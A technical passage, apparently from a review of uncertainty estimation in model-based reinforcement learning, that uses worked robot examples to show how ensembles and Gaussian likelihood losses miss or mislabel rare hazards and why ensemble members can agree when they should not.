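The proposed remedy adds a training term that keeps predictions responsive to the action where data are plentiful. This made unfamiliar actions easier to detect in simulation and on a real robot, but it does not make the predictions for those actions correct.

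### A hazard that has not yet occurred

Suppose the robot in the grip example has made its 1,000 tries without a jump, which has a probability of about 37 per cent.

Every member then trains only on ordinary outcomes, which have a standard deviation of 0.1. Resampling the log shifts the average outcome by about 0.1/√1000, so the members' means differ by about 0.003. Their predicted standard deviations are also all close to 0.1, so the members barely disagree. A hazardous jump would lie 100 standard deviations from each mean, and each member's Gaussian assigns it a probability smaller than 1 in 10^2000.

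A better score could not extract a warning from these predictions. Suppose a second action has the same ordinary scatter but never produces a jump. As long as no jump has occurred, both actions generate logs with exactly the same statistics, so the resulting ensembles have the same statistics too. Any alarm calculated from the members' outputs, whether it uses the means, the variances or anything else, therefore goes off equally often for both actions, and its AUC for telling them apart is exactly 0.5. Using more members or larger networks would not change this.

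Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018) point out in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* that resampling provides no uncertainty beyond what the observed data contain. If an agent has only ever received rewards of zero, every resample consists of zeros, and the ensemble members may all learn to predict zero everywhere. *Bootstrapped model learning and error correction for planning with uncertainty* (2020) notes the same limitation for learned dynamics models.

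Osband and colleagues propose adding a fixed random function to each ensemble member and training only the rest of the member, so that the sum of the two fits the data. The random functions keep the members' predictions different where there are no data. This could help with the ledge but not with the grip, because training fits each member's sum to the thousand outcomes recorded at that input, and the members agree again.

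### What a simple count provides

A much simpler method does give a warning here. Let r be the unknown probability of a jump on each try, and begin by treating every value of r between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After N tries without a jump, Bayes' rule gives r the probability density

p(r) = (N + 1)(1 − r)^N

This is a Beta distribution with mean 1/(N + 2). Its 95 per cent upper bound, which r has a 5 per cent probability of exceeding, is 1 − 0.05^(1/(N + 1)). For N = 1,000, the estimated probability of a jump is 1/1,002 and the upper bound is about 3/1,000.

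A planner would make quite different decisions with these estimates. Suppose the risky grip yields 4 more reward per try than a slower, safe one, and a jump reduces the reward by 10,000.

| Basis for the decision | Probability of a jump | Expected loss per try | Net value of the risky grip |
|---|---|---|---|
| True dynamics | 0.001 | 10 | −6 |
| Ensemble | practically 0 | 0 | +4 |
| Count, mean | 1/1,002 | 9.98 | −5.98 |
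| Count, upper bound | about 0.003 | about 30 | about −26 |

The planner with the ensemble chooses the risky grip every time, while the planner with the count chooses the safe one. Over the next 1,000 lifts, the planner with the ensemble predicts a gain of 4,000, but on average it will lose 6,000, and it has a 63 per cent chance of at least one jump.

A penalty on disagreement could not replace the missing loss. To turn a disagreement of 0.003 into a penalty of 10, the planner would need a weight of about 3,200. The same weight would give a penalty of 100 to a harmless action with the same number of tries and ten times the scatter. The disagreement left after many tries depends on noise and sample size, not on the loss from a jump.

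The count also has serious limits. Its mean is so close to the truth only because the robot happens to have made about 1/r tries. The harmless action has a similar log, so the count would give it the same estimate of 1/1,002. The estimate therefore reflects how little the testing has ruled out and cannot identify the dangerous action. It also depends on the starting assumption, and another standard choice, which favours values of r near 0 and 1, halves it to about 1/2,000. With the original assumption, the planner would accept the dangerous grip after 1,499 more clean tries, and the grip has a 22 per cent chance of passing that test.

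Someone must also decide which lifts to count together. If only 100 of the 1,000 lifts involved oily parts, the estimate for oily parts alone is 1/102, about ten times the estimate for all 1,000.

Above all, the count works only because someone named the jump as a possible outcome and gave it a probability above zero before any had occurred. Naming it would not be enough for an ordinary ensemble, because if each member had an extra output for "jump" and learned its probability by maximum likelihood, 1,000 clean tries would push all those probabilities towards zero together. If the arm's designer had listed slips but never considered that a part might crack in the gripper, the count would give no estimate for cracks, however many lifts it included.

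## How a hazard seen a few times is treated as noise

Suppose the jump has now happened once in the robot's 1,000 tries of the grip. Each ensemble member is trained on that jump but can only predict a single Gaussian. It therefore predicts more noise for the grip than before, while still giving another jump practically no probability.

The calculations below are for an idealised fit at one input, where the state and action are identical on every try and training reaches the lowest possible loss.

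### What one jump does to a Gaussian fit

If the ordinary outcomes average zero, the log contains 999 values near 0, with a variance of 0.01, and one value of 10. The fitted Gaussian takes its mean and variance from these records:

μ = 10 / 1,000 = 0.01

σ² ≈ 0.01 + 10² / 1,000 = 0.11

The predicted standard deviation rises from 0.1 to 0.33, so the jump now lies about 30 standard deviations from the mean instead of 100. A jump that large is still almost impossible under a Gaussian. *Robust Gaussian Filtering using a Pseudo Measurement* (2015) points out that an engineer who believed in a Gaussian sensor model would have to bet at odds of 7 × 10^14 to 1 against any measurement more than 8 standard deviations away. For this jump, the odds are about 10^199 to 1. A planner that uses this model predicts no loss from the grip, although the log records one.

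The wider Gaussian is also wrong close to the mean. It gives a 13 per cent chance that the part ends up more than 0.5 units from its usual position, but this happens only about once in 1,000 tries. If a shelf stood 0.5 units away, the planner would plan for frequent collisions with it but not for the jump.

A larger jump would not stand out any more clearly, because it would also raise the predicted variance. If a jump of size J makes up a share p of the tries, and the ordinary variance is σ₀², the fit places the jump

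(1 − p)J / √(σ₀² + p(1 − p)J²)

standard deviations from the mean. As J grows, this approaches √((1 − p)/p), which is about 32 for a jump that happens once in 1,000 tries. Only a higher frequency brings the hazard within the model's range. The next table supposes that the robot suffers the loss of 10,000 whenever the part moves more than 5 units in the direction of the jump.

| Jumps in 1,000 tries | Predicted mean | Predicted standard deviation | Predicted probability of the loss | Predicted loss per try | Recorded loss per try |
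|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.33 | about 10^-51 | 0 | 10 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 5 × 10^-7 | 0.005 | 100 |
| 100 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 0.09 | about 910 | 1,000 |

The Gaussian's estimate becomes reasonable only when the hazard is no longer rare.

*Robust Gaussian Filtering* recommends distributions with heavier tails, which give extreme values more probability. For example, a Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom and a scale of 0.1 gives the loss a probability of about 1 in 110,000. This is far higher than under the Gaussian, but still about a hundredth of the recorded rate.

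### What resampling changes

Because Chua and colleagues resample the log with replacement, a member of PETS may train on several copies of the jump or on none. The number of copies closely follows a Poisson distribution with a mean of 1, and determines what the member predicts:

| Copies of the jump | Share of members | Predicted mean | Predicted variance | Distance to the jump, in standard deviations |
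|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37% | 0.00 | 0.01 | 100 |
| 1 | 37% | 0.01 | 0.11 | 30 |
| 2 | 18% | 0.02 | 0.21 | 22 |
| 3 | 6% | 0.03 | 0.31 | 18 |

Even a member with three copies gives the jump practically no probability.

The members' predicted means hardly differ. Each copy of the jump moves a member's mean by 0.01, and the number of copies has a variance of 1, so the jump gives the means a variance of 0.01², or 0.0001. It added 0.1 to the variance of the outcomes, a thousand times as much. In general, the average of n records varies between resamples with a variance equal to the variance of the records divided by n. Disagreement therefore reflects only about 1/n of the variance that the hazard adds, whatever the size of the jump, and the ensemble treats almost all of that variance as noise.

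The predicted variances differ much more. In about 89 per cent of five-member ensembles, some but not all members have trained on the jump. A member trained on one copy of the jump predicts 11 times the variance of a member trained on none. Over many resamples, the predicted variance has a standard deviation of about 0.1, or 91 per cent of its average.

For ordinary Gaussian noise, this relative spread is only √(2/n), about 4 per cent after 1,000 tries. It can therefore distinguish the grip from a harmless action whose outcomes simply scatter more widely, which neither the disagreement in means nor the total spread can do:

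| Signal after 1,000 tries | Harmless, scatter 0.1 | Harmless, scatter 0.33 | Grip with one jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of the means | 0.003 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| Total standard deviation | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Relative spread of predicted variances | 4% | 4% | 91% |

The spread in the members' predicted variances is widest after the first jump and then shrinks. If the log contains k jumps, a resample contains k on average, with a standard deviation of about √k, so the relative spread falls as 1/√k. It is about 50 per cent after four jumps in 4,000 tries and 10 per cent after 100 jumps in 100,000. By then the members predict nearly the same noise level, although the grip is as dangerous as before. A wide spread can also mean that the robot has little experience. For a harmless action tried only ten times, the expected relative spread is 45 per cent.

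Established uncertainty scores respond to the jump very differently. In an ensemble whose five resamples contain 0, 0, 1, 1 and 2 copies of the jump, MOPO's penalty, the largest predicted variance, rises from 0.01 to 0.21. MOReL's score, the largest distance between two predicted means, is only 0.02. Infoprop gives more weight to the two members that never trained on the jump, so it estimates the noise variance at 0.022, about a quarter of the members' average of 0.09. It would calculate an uncertainty of only about 0.0001 for this grip. A method that relies on Infoprop to limit its rollouts, such as the one in *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026), would therefore probably treat the model as sufficiently certain here.

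If all the members are fully trained on the same records, both kinds of spread disappear. The loss at this input has a single minimum, at a mean of 0.01 and a variance of 0.11, and every member reaches it. This applies to implementations such as OmniSafe's, which do not resample the log. In practice, their members still differ because they start from different weights and stop training early, but these differences do not reflect how little evidence there is about the jump.

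Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, make the same distinction in general terms. They separate data uncertainty, which comes from having drawn one dataset rather than another, from procedural uncertainty, which comes from random choices in training. They argue that existing methods do not fully capture both, and many capture only the procedural part. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about ensembles that do not resample, but finds that training randomness appears to be the larger component overall, which would explain why such ensembles work well. This is less reassuring for a hazard recorded once, because the uncertainty then depends on whether that one record happened to enter the log.

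### Why training neglects difficult records

The recorded state in a real log is never exactly the same twice, so a flexible network could learn the jump as a feature of the particular sensor readings at which it occurred. Wong-Toi, Boyd and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Pathologies of Deep Heteroskedastic Regression*, found that large networks that predict both a mean and a variance tend towards one of two extremes. Either the mean passes through every training point and the predicted variance shrinks to almost nothing, or the mean is nearly flat and the network models every deviation as noise. Slight changes in regularization, which penalises complicated functions, can move a network from one extreme to the other.

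Neither extreme is much use for the grip. A network at the first extreme would predict a jump at one exact set of sensor readings and no chance of one at nearly identical readings. A network at the second would treat the jump as noise, as in the idealised fit, and could also treat as noise a hazard it could have learned to predict.

Seitzer, Tavakoli and colleagues (2022), in *On the Pitfalls of Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Estimation with Probabilistic Neural Networks*, traced this second problem to the way the loss weights its records. Training adjusts the predicted mean in proportion to the gradient of the loss, which for one record is

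(μ − s′) / σ²

The gradient for the mean shrinks as the predicted variance grows. Once the network predicts a large variance for a record, that record has less influence on the mean, so the error persists and keeps the predicted variance large.

Suppose a dynamics model predicts a robot arm's motion through empty air with an error of 0.01 and its contact with an object with an error of 1. If the predicted variances match the squared errors, the gradient of the likelihood loss for each record has a size of 1 divided by the error, which is 100 for free motion and 1 for contact. With squared error as the loss, the gradients would be 0.01 and 1. Training on the likelihood therefore goes mostly into refining the free-motion predictions, which were already good.

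Seitzer and colleagues showed the effect on a curve that any moderately sized network should learn easily, 0.4 sin(2πx) with noise of standard deviation 0.01. A network trained with squared error reached the best possible fit in 100,000 updates. With the Gaussian likelihood, it had fitted only part of the curve after 10 million updates and predicted high noise for the rest. No combination of optimiser and settings that Seitzer and colleagues tried brought the error below 0.1, ten times the noise level. By the end of training, the badly fitted points had about as much influence as if they were sampled with probability 1 in 100,000, compared with 1 in 1,000 under uniform sampling.

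The failure required two problems to occur together. Early in training, the network could represent little more than a straight line through that part of the curve, with errors above the line balancing errors below it. The loss then reduced the weight of those points before the network had learned the features needed to fit them.

The same happened with learned dynamics in ObjectSlide, a simulated one-dimensional task in which the model predicts an object's movement from its current state and the agent's action. Networks trained with the likelihood predicted the easy transitions very accurately but neglected a long tail of difficult ones. Seitzer and colleagues inspected the neglected records and found that they were "the most important data points", because they captured non-trivial physical interactions. The records were predictable, but the predicted variance hid the networks' failure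 to learn them. On Fetch-PickAndPlace, a simulated task in which a robot arm moves an object, training effectively ignored some records.

Other researchers have called this weighting an advantage because it lets a network ignore outliers. Seitzer and colleagues accept that this is desirable when the outliers are noise. But a rare hazard also looks like an outlier in the log, so the loss down-weights it too.

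### A loss that restores the balance

The remedy that Seitzer and colleagues propose, β-NLL, multiplies each record's loss by σ^(2β), with β between 0 and 1. Training treats this factor as a constant, so the network cannot lower the loss by manipulating the weight. The gradient for the mean becomes

(μ − s′) / σ^(2 − 2β)

With β = 0 this is the ordinary likelihood, and with β = 1 the mean trains as it would under squared error. With β = 0.5, the free-motion and contact records in the example above each have a gradient of size 1.

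Seitzer and colleagues tuned each loss separately and averaged the test errors over five training runs:

| Loss | ObjectSlide, error | Fetch-PickAndPlace, error |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood (β = 0) | 0.0192 | 0.00163 |
| β-NLL, β = 0.5 | 0.0064 | 0.00096 |
| β-NLL, β = 1 | 0.0074 | 0.00102 |
| Squared error, no predicted variance | 0.0068 | 0.00103 |

Compared with the ordinary likelihood, β = 0.5 cut the error by two thirds on ObjectSlide and by about 40 per cent on Fetch-PickAndPlace. It also improved the likelihood score, slightly on ObjectSlide and clearly on Fetch-PickAndPlace. A network that predicted a Student's t-distribution had a better likelihood score on both tasks but a larger error, more than twice as large on ObjectSlide.

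β-NLL can help with a hazard that the network could learn to predict but has given up on. It does nothing for the random jump in the grip example, because all 1,000 records there share one input and therefore one predicted variance. The factor σ^(2β) multiplies every record by the same amount, and the lowest point of the loss stays at a mean of 0.01 and a variance of 0.11.

Later work supports the diagnosis only in part. In *Beyond Homoscedasticity*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) derive the same weakening of the gradient for rare target values. Their method, DUO, trains the mean and the variance with separate losses, and gives records more weight in the mean's loss if their target is rare or their predicted variance is high. In a test that involved estimating people's ages from photographs, the average error for ages with fewer than 20 training photographs fell from 13.4 years with squared-error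 training to 10.8 with the separate losses, and to 9.9 with the full method. For the best-represented ages, it rose slightly, from 6.7 to 7.0 years. Squared error doesn't have the gradient problem, so the comparison shows that extra weight helps with rare targets, but not that the likelihood causes poor predictions for them. Extra weight would also be harmful for a truly random jump, because it would pull the predicted mean towards a point between the two outcomes, where the part never ends up.

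Jordahn, Harrison and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Heteroskedastic Regression*, mostly did not see the problem. They trained networks on molecules, photographs of faces and two tabular datasets until the error of the predicted mean stopped improving. All the losses then gave similar average errors, although β-NLL was slightly better on most targets. Jordahn and colleagues suspect that earlier researchers often stopped training too soon because they monitored the likelihood instead of the error. Stopping too soon cannot explain the failure on the sine curve, where 10 million updates were not enough. Network size may partly explain the difference, since Seitzer and colleagues also found that larger networks tended to do better. An average error can also hide a few poorly fitted records, which are the ones that matter for hazards.

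Jordahn and colleagues' networks instead predicted variances close to zero, because the networks were flexible enough to fit the noise in the training data. The variances often still ranked the inputs correctly, and a single scaling factor fitted on held-out data brought them back to a sensible size. But if the held-out data don't include a rare jump, this correction can only restore the noise level of ordinary outcomes.

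### When noise is the wrong name

Whether the hazard should be treated as noise depends on its cause. If the jump is truly random, classifying it as aleatoric uncertainty is correct, but the ensemble misrepresents a rare, large jump as a general widening of the distribution.

Even when the jumps are labelled correctly, their rate remains uncertain. Under the counting rule used earlier for a log without jumps, one jump in 1,000 tries gives an estimated probability of 0.002, with a 90 per cent interval from about 0.0004 to 0.005. The expected loss per try could therefore range from about 4 to nearly 50. This uncertainty is epistemic, since more lifts would reduce it, but the disagreement between the ensemble members' means barely reflects it.

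If oil on the part causes every slip, as in the earlier example, the slip is noise only when the robot has no oil sensor. If the robot has the sensor but has handled few oily parts, treating the slip as noise is a mistake, because oil is a rare input whose effect the network has failed to learn.

One record is seldom enough to decide between these explanations. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 lifts involved oily parts, and the only slip happened during one of those 100. A slip unrelated to oil would have had a 10 per cent chance of involving an oily part, so this evidence favours oil as the cause by a factor of only ten. Three slips, all on oily parts, would favour it by a factor of 1,000. An engineer could settle the question sooner by deliberately testing oily parts, but a model that treats the slip as noise gives them no reason to run that test.

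All the members of an ensemble can also treat real structure as noise. Jiménez and colleagues trained an ensemble on a curve that oscillates rapidly with almost no noise on the left and flattens out with a lot of noise on the right. On the left, the members smoothed over the oscillations and predicted a large variance to account for the error. Their disagreement stayed low there, even though they had the most left to learn in that region.

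*JUCAL* (2026) argues that model error ends up in the noise estimate only when the models are too simple for the problem, and that sufficiently expressive models remove the inconsistency. Jiménez and colleagues dispute this kind of argument, saying that finite data and regularization cause systematic errors even when the network can represent the true function. When a hazard is rare, theirs is the stronger argument, because a larger network cannot make up for having only one record of the hazard.

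Whether uncertainty is classified as epistemic or aleatoric affects how designers respond to it. Wang and colleagues write that epistemic uncertainty can justify collecting information or restricting what the robot does, while aleatoric uncertainty can call for robust control even after more data is collected. If a robot's designers mistake the oil problem for noise, they might add padding around the gripper instead of looking for the cause.

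Whether disagreement is called epistemic uncertainty or noise can also depend on how engineers use the ensemble. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) compares two uses of the same members. If an engineer will eventually deploy one member, the disagreement reflects uncertainty about which to choose, so it counts as epistemic. If the engineer deploys the average of all the members as a single predictor, no choice remains, and the same disagreement becomes part of that predictor's noise.

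### A planner that avoids noise and seeks ignorance

Vlastelica, Blaes and colleagues (2023), in *Mind the Uncertainty*, added both kinds of uncertainty to PETS's score for a plan, which otherwise counts only expected reward. Their method for separating the two is called PETSUS, and the planner that uses it is RAZER. Besides the usual particles, each member rolls its own mean prediction forward. At every future step, PETSUS then measures epistemic uncertainty as

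variance of the members' means + variance of their predicted variances

The second term captures the signal that the disagreement in means misses after a single jump. For the grip, the variance of the means is about 0.0001 and the variance of the predicted variances is about 0.01, so the second term makes up nearly all of the total. But the two terms have different units, so measuring positions in centimetres instead of metres would multiply the first by 10,000 and the second by 100 million.

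RAZER adds up three adjustments along each candidate plan:

- a penalty proportional to the square root of the average predicted variance
- a bonus proportional to the square root of the epistemic uncertainty
- a large penalty at any step where the predicted probability of entering a forbidden region exceeds a threshold δ

RAZER treats noise and ignorance differently because noise makes a robot hard to control however much it learns, while ignorance is worth removing through exploration. After one jump, the grip would have a noise term of about 0.33 and an ignorance term of about 0.10, before RAZER applies its weights. The ignorance term would have been only 0.01 if it counted the means alone. Counting more than the means makes the ensemble more sensitive to the jump, but RAZER then rewards the robot for repeating the grip. That makes sense in a simulator, where a failure does no damage,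 but not for a robot that loses 10,000 each time.

Vlastelica and colleagues tested their planner, RAZER, in BridgeMaze, a simulation in which a cube has to cross a pool of lava by one of three bridges. The longest bridge has walls, a shorter one has no walls but is calm, and the shortest lies in a crosswind whose strength and direction change at random every few simulation steps. A PETS-type planner reached the goal in 58 per cent of 50 runs, because it sometimes tried the windy bridge and the cube was blown off. With a penalty on noise, RAZER succeeded in up to 96 per cent. Still heavier penalties made it so cautious that the cube moved slowly and earned less reward.

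The difference is too large to be chance, even though 96 per cent was the best result among several penalty weights. It shows that a planner can benefit from a noise estimate that it would otherwise average away. But both planners used a model trained on plenty of data from every part of the maze, including the windy bridge, and the wind was a frequent disturbance. The experiment therefore doesn't test whether an ensemble detects a hazard that appears only once or twice in its training data.

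In two further experiments, the planners used copies of the true simulator with the correct noise instead of a learned model, so the results show what the penalties achieve when the noise estimate is already right. In one, a robot arm had to move a box while random noise loosened its grip. RAZER learned to slide the box along the table until it was past the noisy area, and dropped it in fewer than 20 of 100 runs even under considerable noise. In the other, a four-legged robot leaned over a fragile object and almost never touched it.

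The limit on the probability of entering a forbidden region would not protect the robot from the jump either. RAZER calculates that probability quickly by fitting a Gaussian to the particles at each step. If the forbidden region starts 5 units away, the estimated probability for the grip is about 10^-51, below any threshold a designer would set.

### Should a planner separate the two?

Several planners deliberately ignore the distinction. Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2022), in *One Risk to Rule Them All*, argue that a policy should avoid the risk of a bad outcome whether it comes from randomness in the world or from gaps in the data. Their method, 1R2R, learns from a fixed log and trains the policy on rollouts from an ensemble, with the predicted transitions shifted towards bad outcomes. They prove that, if the members' means are normally distributed with variance σ_E², each member has noise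 variance σ_A², and the value of the next state changes linearly at a rate K, then the value of a random next state has variance

K²(σ_A² + σ_E²)

A policy that is averse to this variance avoids both kinds of uncertainty without having to tell them apart.

Rigter and colleagues illustrate this with a single decision. Ordinary training selects an action outside the recorded range, where the ensemble happens to predict high rewards. Among the recorded actions, the one with the highest average reward also has widely varying outcomes. When they valued each action by the average of its worst 10 per cent of outcomes, the best choice was a recorded action with a lower average reward and less variation. In larger tests, their method, 1R2R, performed well on deterministic benchmarks and outperformed earlier risk-averse methods when the environment was random.

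In *Risk Sensitive Model-Based Reinforcement Learning using Uncertainty Guided Planning*, Radic Webster and Flach (2021) modified PETS to penalise the total variance of its particles. They acknowledge that this does not fully separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty, but add that penalising noise can be useful if the noise makes the robot hard to control. They trained an ensemble on cartpole data without any transitions in which the pole tilted more than 6 degrees to one side. The penalty reduced the time the pole spent in the missing range, but also lowered the reward somewhat. The test used only three training runs. It also treated unfamiliar states as unsafe by definition, so it did not measure whether the penalty prevents harm.

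*Analytic Planning under Uncertainty with Moment Closure* (2026) goes further and replaces the ensemble with one Gaussian that has the same mean and total covariance. Planning is faster because the planner no longer samples members, but the Gaussian doesn't preserve the difference between the members' variances, which was the only signal that distinguished the grip from a harmless action with wide scatter.

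These approaches disagree less than they appear to. A robot that explores needs to separate noise from uncertainty that more data would reduce, because otherwise it would keep returning to the windy bridge, where the noise remains however much data it collects. A robot that only has to avoid harm on its next action needs this separation less, and Vlastelica and colleagues write that for their safety limit separation is "neither required nor desirable".

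For a hazard seen once, penalising the total spread is safer than penalising the disagreement in means. The total standard deviation of the grip is 0.33, but the standard deviation of the means is only 0.01, so a penalty on the means alone would leave out almost everything the members had learned from the jump. However, a penalty on the total spread is just as large for a harmless action with the same scatter.

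Neither choice restores the size of the loss. With the true probabilities, the worst 10 per cent of the grip's outcomes have an average loss of 100, ten times the overall average, so a planner that values actions by their worst 10 per cent of outcomes would have a strong reason to avoid the grip. But if the planner samples outcomes from the fitted Gaussian, and the loss starts only beyond 5 units, practically no sampled outcome includes the loss and the average is zero. Risk aversion then helps only if the value already falls at smaller distances, as it does under the linear assumption in Rigter and colleagues' proof. That assumption might fit a part that slips gradually out of the gripper, but it does not fit a robot that is safe right up to the edge of a loading bay.

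## Why ensemble members agree when they should not

A penalty on disagreement, or on the total spread, can expose missing knowledge only if the members' predictions differ where they are wrong. Sometimes they don't, as in ensemble collapse, where the members converge on nearly the same predictions even when the data do not determine the answer.

Disagreement can measure only what differs between members. Write member b's prediction as

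f_b = truth + c + e_b

where c is the error that all members share and e_b is the rest of that member's error, which averages zero over the ensemble. The members' average squared error is c² plus the average of e_b², but their squared disagreement is the average of e_b² alone. If the ground beyond the ledge lies 1.2 metres lower and all five members predict level floor to within about a centimetre, their error is 1.2 metres and their disagreement is 0.01. Anything the members have in common can add to c.

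### The same data

All members learn from the same log, or from resamples of it. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) gives a simple case in which more of the same data can never reduce the uncertainty. A hidden coin flip decides which outcome is likely in one region, but every training record comes from another region, where the coin has no effect. Similarly, driving around the warehouse floor cannot reveal whether the loading bay has a barrier, however long the log becomes. If a small share η of the records comes from the region where the coin matters, the uncertainty barely falls until the log contains around 1/η records.

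An ensemble should keep disagreeing in such a case, but Young shows that good training can remove the disagreement. Eight small networks trained on many repetitions of the problem, with a new coin flip each time. Without knowing how the coin landed, the best prediction is 50 per cent, and all eight networks learned to make it. Their disagreement, measured as mutual information (the same quantity as the expected information gain above), fell from 0.231 early in training to 0.00035 at the end. The correct value was 0.368 throughout.

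An ensemble of dynamics models trained on logs from many warehouses, half of them with a barrier, could have the same problem. Every member would predict a fall with probability one half, so the ensemble would treat the uncertainty as noise, even though looking at the loading bay would show whether it has a barrier.

An ensemble trained on a single log is closer to the opposite extreme, in which many different functions fit the data. For linear models with more weights than records, Young derives the variance of the members' predictions at an input x as

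α² ‖Px‖²

where α is the scale of the random starting weights and Px is the part of x that lies in directions absent from the data. This correctly ranks inputs by how far they depart from the data. But doubling α doubles the disagreement without any change in what the log contains, so the size of the disagreement has no fixed meaning.

### The same architecture

Members with the same architecture tend to fill gaps in the data the same way. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (Vieira, Ribeiro and Borovitskiy, 2026) studies networks that make predictions for connected points, such as places on a road map, by repeatedly combining information from neighbouring points. This design favours predictions that change little between neighbours.

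One task was to fill in traffic speeds on a road network from a limited number of measurements. The comparison included a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty grows with distance from the data, here measured along the roads. Lower values are better in both columns:

| Method | Negative log-likelihood | Root-mean-square error |
|---|---|---|
| Same Gaussian everywhere | 1.37 | 16.4 |
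| Single graph network | 2.51 | 13.5 |
| Ensemble of five graph networks | 2.39 | 13.6 |
| Bayesian graph network | 1.32 | 13.4 |
| Gaussian process | 0.98 | 11.1 |

The ensemble predicted speeds better than the constant Gaussian, but was so overconfident that its likelihood score was much worse. Its uncertainty stayed low almost everywhere and sometimes peaked at points with measurements. The task suits a Gaussian process because speeds vary smoothly along roads and the networks had no other informative inputs. But the Bayesian graph network has the same smoothing design and also beat the constant Gaussian, so smoothing alone cannot explain the ensemble's failure.

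On six other datasets, using five members instead of one raised the likelihood of the test data by less than 1 per cent in classification and typically by about 5 per cent in regression. Earlier studies of image tasks had found gains of around 20 per cent. When Vieira and colleagues replaced the ensemble's variance with that of one randomly chosen member, they kept nearly all the gain on two of the three regression datasets. The gain on those two datasets therefore came almost entirely from averaging the members' predictions rather than from measuring their disagreement.

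They also tested covariate shift, a change in the kind of inputs the model receives, by training on points whose neighbours have few links to one another and testing on points in tightly linked neighbourhoods. On the regression dataset, the share of variance the ensemble explained fell from 0.60 to 0.36, yet its likelihood gain over a single network stayed below 3 per cent. On the classification dataset, the gain was below 1 per cent. The members made larger errors but did not disagree enough to improve the likelihood much.

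Vieira and colleagues link this agreement to smoothness with a bound. If every member fits the training points exactly, the sum of the members' variances over all points is at most

(ρ − E_min) / λ

Here ρ bounds the expected roughness of a member's predictions, measured by squared differences between neighbours. E_min is the least roughness a function can have while fitting the training points, and λ is small when some points are poorly connected to the training points. The members can therefore disagree widely only if their predictions are rougher than the data require or if some points are poorly connected. The log has dense data on both sides of the open hatch in the corridor, so the hatch is well connected and unlikely to produce rough predictions.

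Ensemble members can have different weights and still make similar predictions. Vieira and colleagues averaged the members' weights into a single network, which generally performed worse than an individual member. This suggests that the members computed nearly the same function with quite different weights.

### Shared layers

To save computation, some ensembles share their early layers and only give each member separate final layers. Osband and colleagues shared the image-processing layers this way in an agent that played the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*.

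If the shared layers turn a state and action into features φ(s, a), member b predicts g_b(φ(s, a)). Two situations with the same features receive the same predictions from every member, and so the same disagreement. Suppose the shared layers, trained on images of the warehouse floor, produce the same features for the painted edge of the ledge as for an ordinary floor marking. The members will disagree no more at the ledge than at the marking, however different their final layers are. The next section gives measurements of shared and independent members in a robot model. Latent world models add a further problem, a pull towards familiar states.

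### Errors that every available model makes

Ensemble members still share some errors even if they differ in everything except the kind of function they can learn. Jiménez and colleagues divide this shared error into approximation error and estimation bias. Approximation error arises when no model of the chosen kind can represent the truth, as when every member must describe the grip's two peaks with one Gaussian. Estimation bias is the systematic error described earlier, which comes from limited data and regularization. Larger networks do not remove this bias.

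On the rapidly oscillating curve described earlier, the ensemble members included their shared error in the noise they predicted. If the true noise variance is σ² and every member's mean is wrong by the same amount c, each member's predicted variance approaches σ² + c² as the amount of data grows. With a noise level of 0.1 and a shared error of 0.3, each member predicts a variance of 0.10 instead of 0.01, and the disagreement is zero.

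*Can we trust our models?* (2026) accepts that the spread of a model with calibrated epistemic uncertainty cannot represent shared bias, but argues that such a model can still be trustworthy locally. For a hazard, the difficulty is then checking the calibration, which requires recorded outcomes close to the hazard.

### Large networks as hidden averages

A large network might also average away its internal differences. *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (Kirsch, 2024) begins with an explicit case of this averaging, an ensemble whose members are themselves ensembles.

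Suppose that networks trained from different random starts give predictions with mean m and variance v at some input. Form sub-ensembles of M networks each and average the predictions within each one. These averages have variance v/M, so the total variance splits into

v = v/M + v(1 − 1/M)

The variance between sub-ensembles is v/M, and the variance inside them is v(1 − 1/M). As M grows, each sub-ensemble's average approaches m, so the disagreement between sub-ensembles shrinks towards zero. On the ramp, single members disagree by 0.28 metres. Averages of 16 members would disagree by 0.07 metres, and averages of 64 by 0.035 metres. But m may still be just as wrong, because the robot has never driven on the ramp.

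Kirsch makes the argument with mutual information:

I(Y; member) = I(Y; sub-ensemble) + I(Y; member | sub-ensemble)

As M grows, every sub-ensemble's distribution approaches the same average over all the networks training could produce, so the sub-ensemble term falls to zero. On the ramp, each large sub-ensemble would predict a variance of about 0.02 + 0.08 = 0.10, and anyone comparing only the sub-ensembles would classify all of that variance as noise.

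In a small regression test, Kirsch fitted networks to four noisy points from a sine curve and compared ten sub-ensembles at a time. Disagreement between the sub-ensembles fell steadily as each grew from 1 to 64 networks, even far from the data. Random forests, which average many decision trees, behaved the same way.

A larger test used 24 image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of objects and animals. Kirsch regrouped these classifiers, from 24 single networks to two groups of 12, and measured disagreement between the groups on photographs of house numbers, which were not in the training data. As the groups grew, disagreement fell and became a somewhat worse signal for detecting the unfamiliar images. The networks never changed, so the grouping alone caused the fall.

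A single large network may work like one of these groups, but this is less certain. Kirsch trained ensembles of ten networks on handwritten digits and tested them on pictures of clothing. When the layers were made 128 times as wide, the difference in average disagreement between clothing and digits fell from 0.188 to 0.100, but the AUC for telling the two apart rose slightly, from 0.824 to 0.848. The wider networks still separated clothing from digits at least as well, so the main risk is reusing an alarm threshold set for smaller networks.

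Kirsch also extracted ten sub-networks from one wide digit classifier by switching off different weights. Their disagreement came close to that of ten separately trained networks. This fits the idea of a hidden ensemble, but the search for sub-networks rewarded differences between them, so it may have created some of the disagreement. Kirsch presents hidden averaging only as a hypothesis.

The theory of very wide networks only partly supports the idea that ensemble members agree when they should not. Kirsch cites the limit in which every random initialization leads to the same function. But in Jin and Montúfar's analysis, described earlier, a very wide network keeps part of its random initial function wherever data are missing, so ensemble members still disagree somewhat there.

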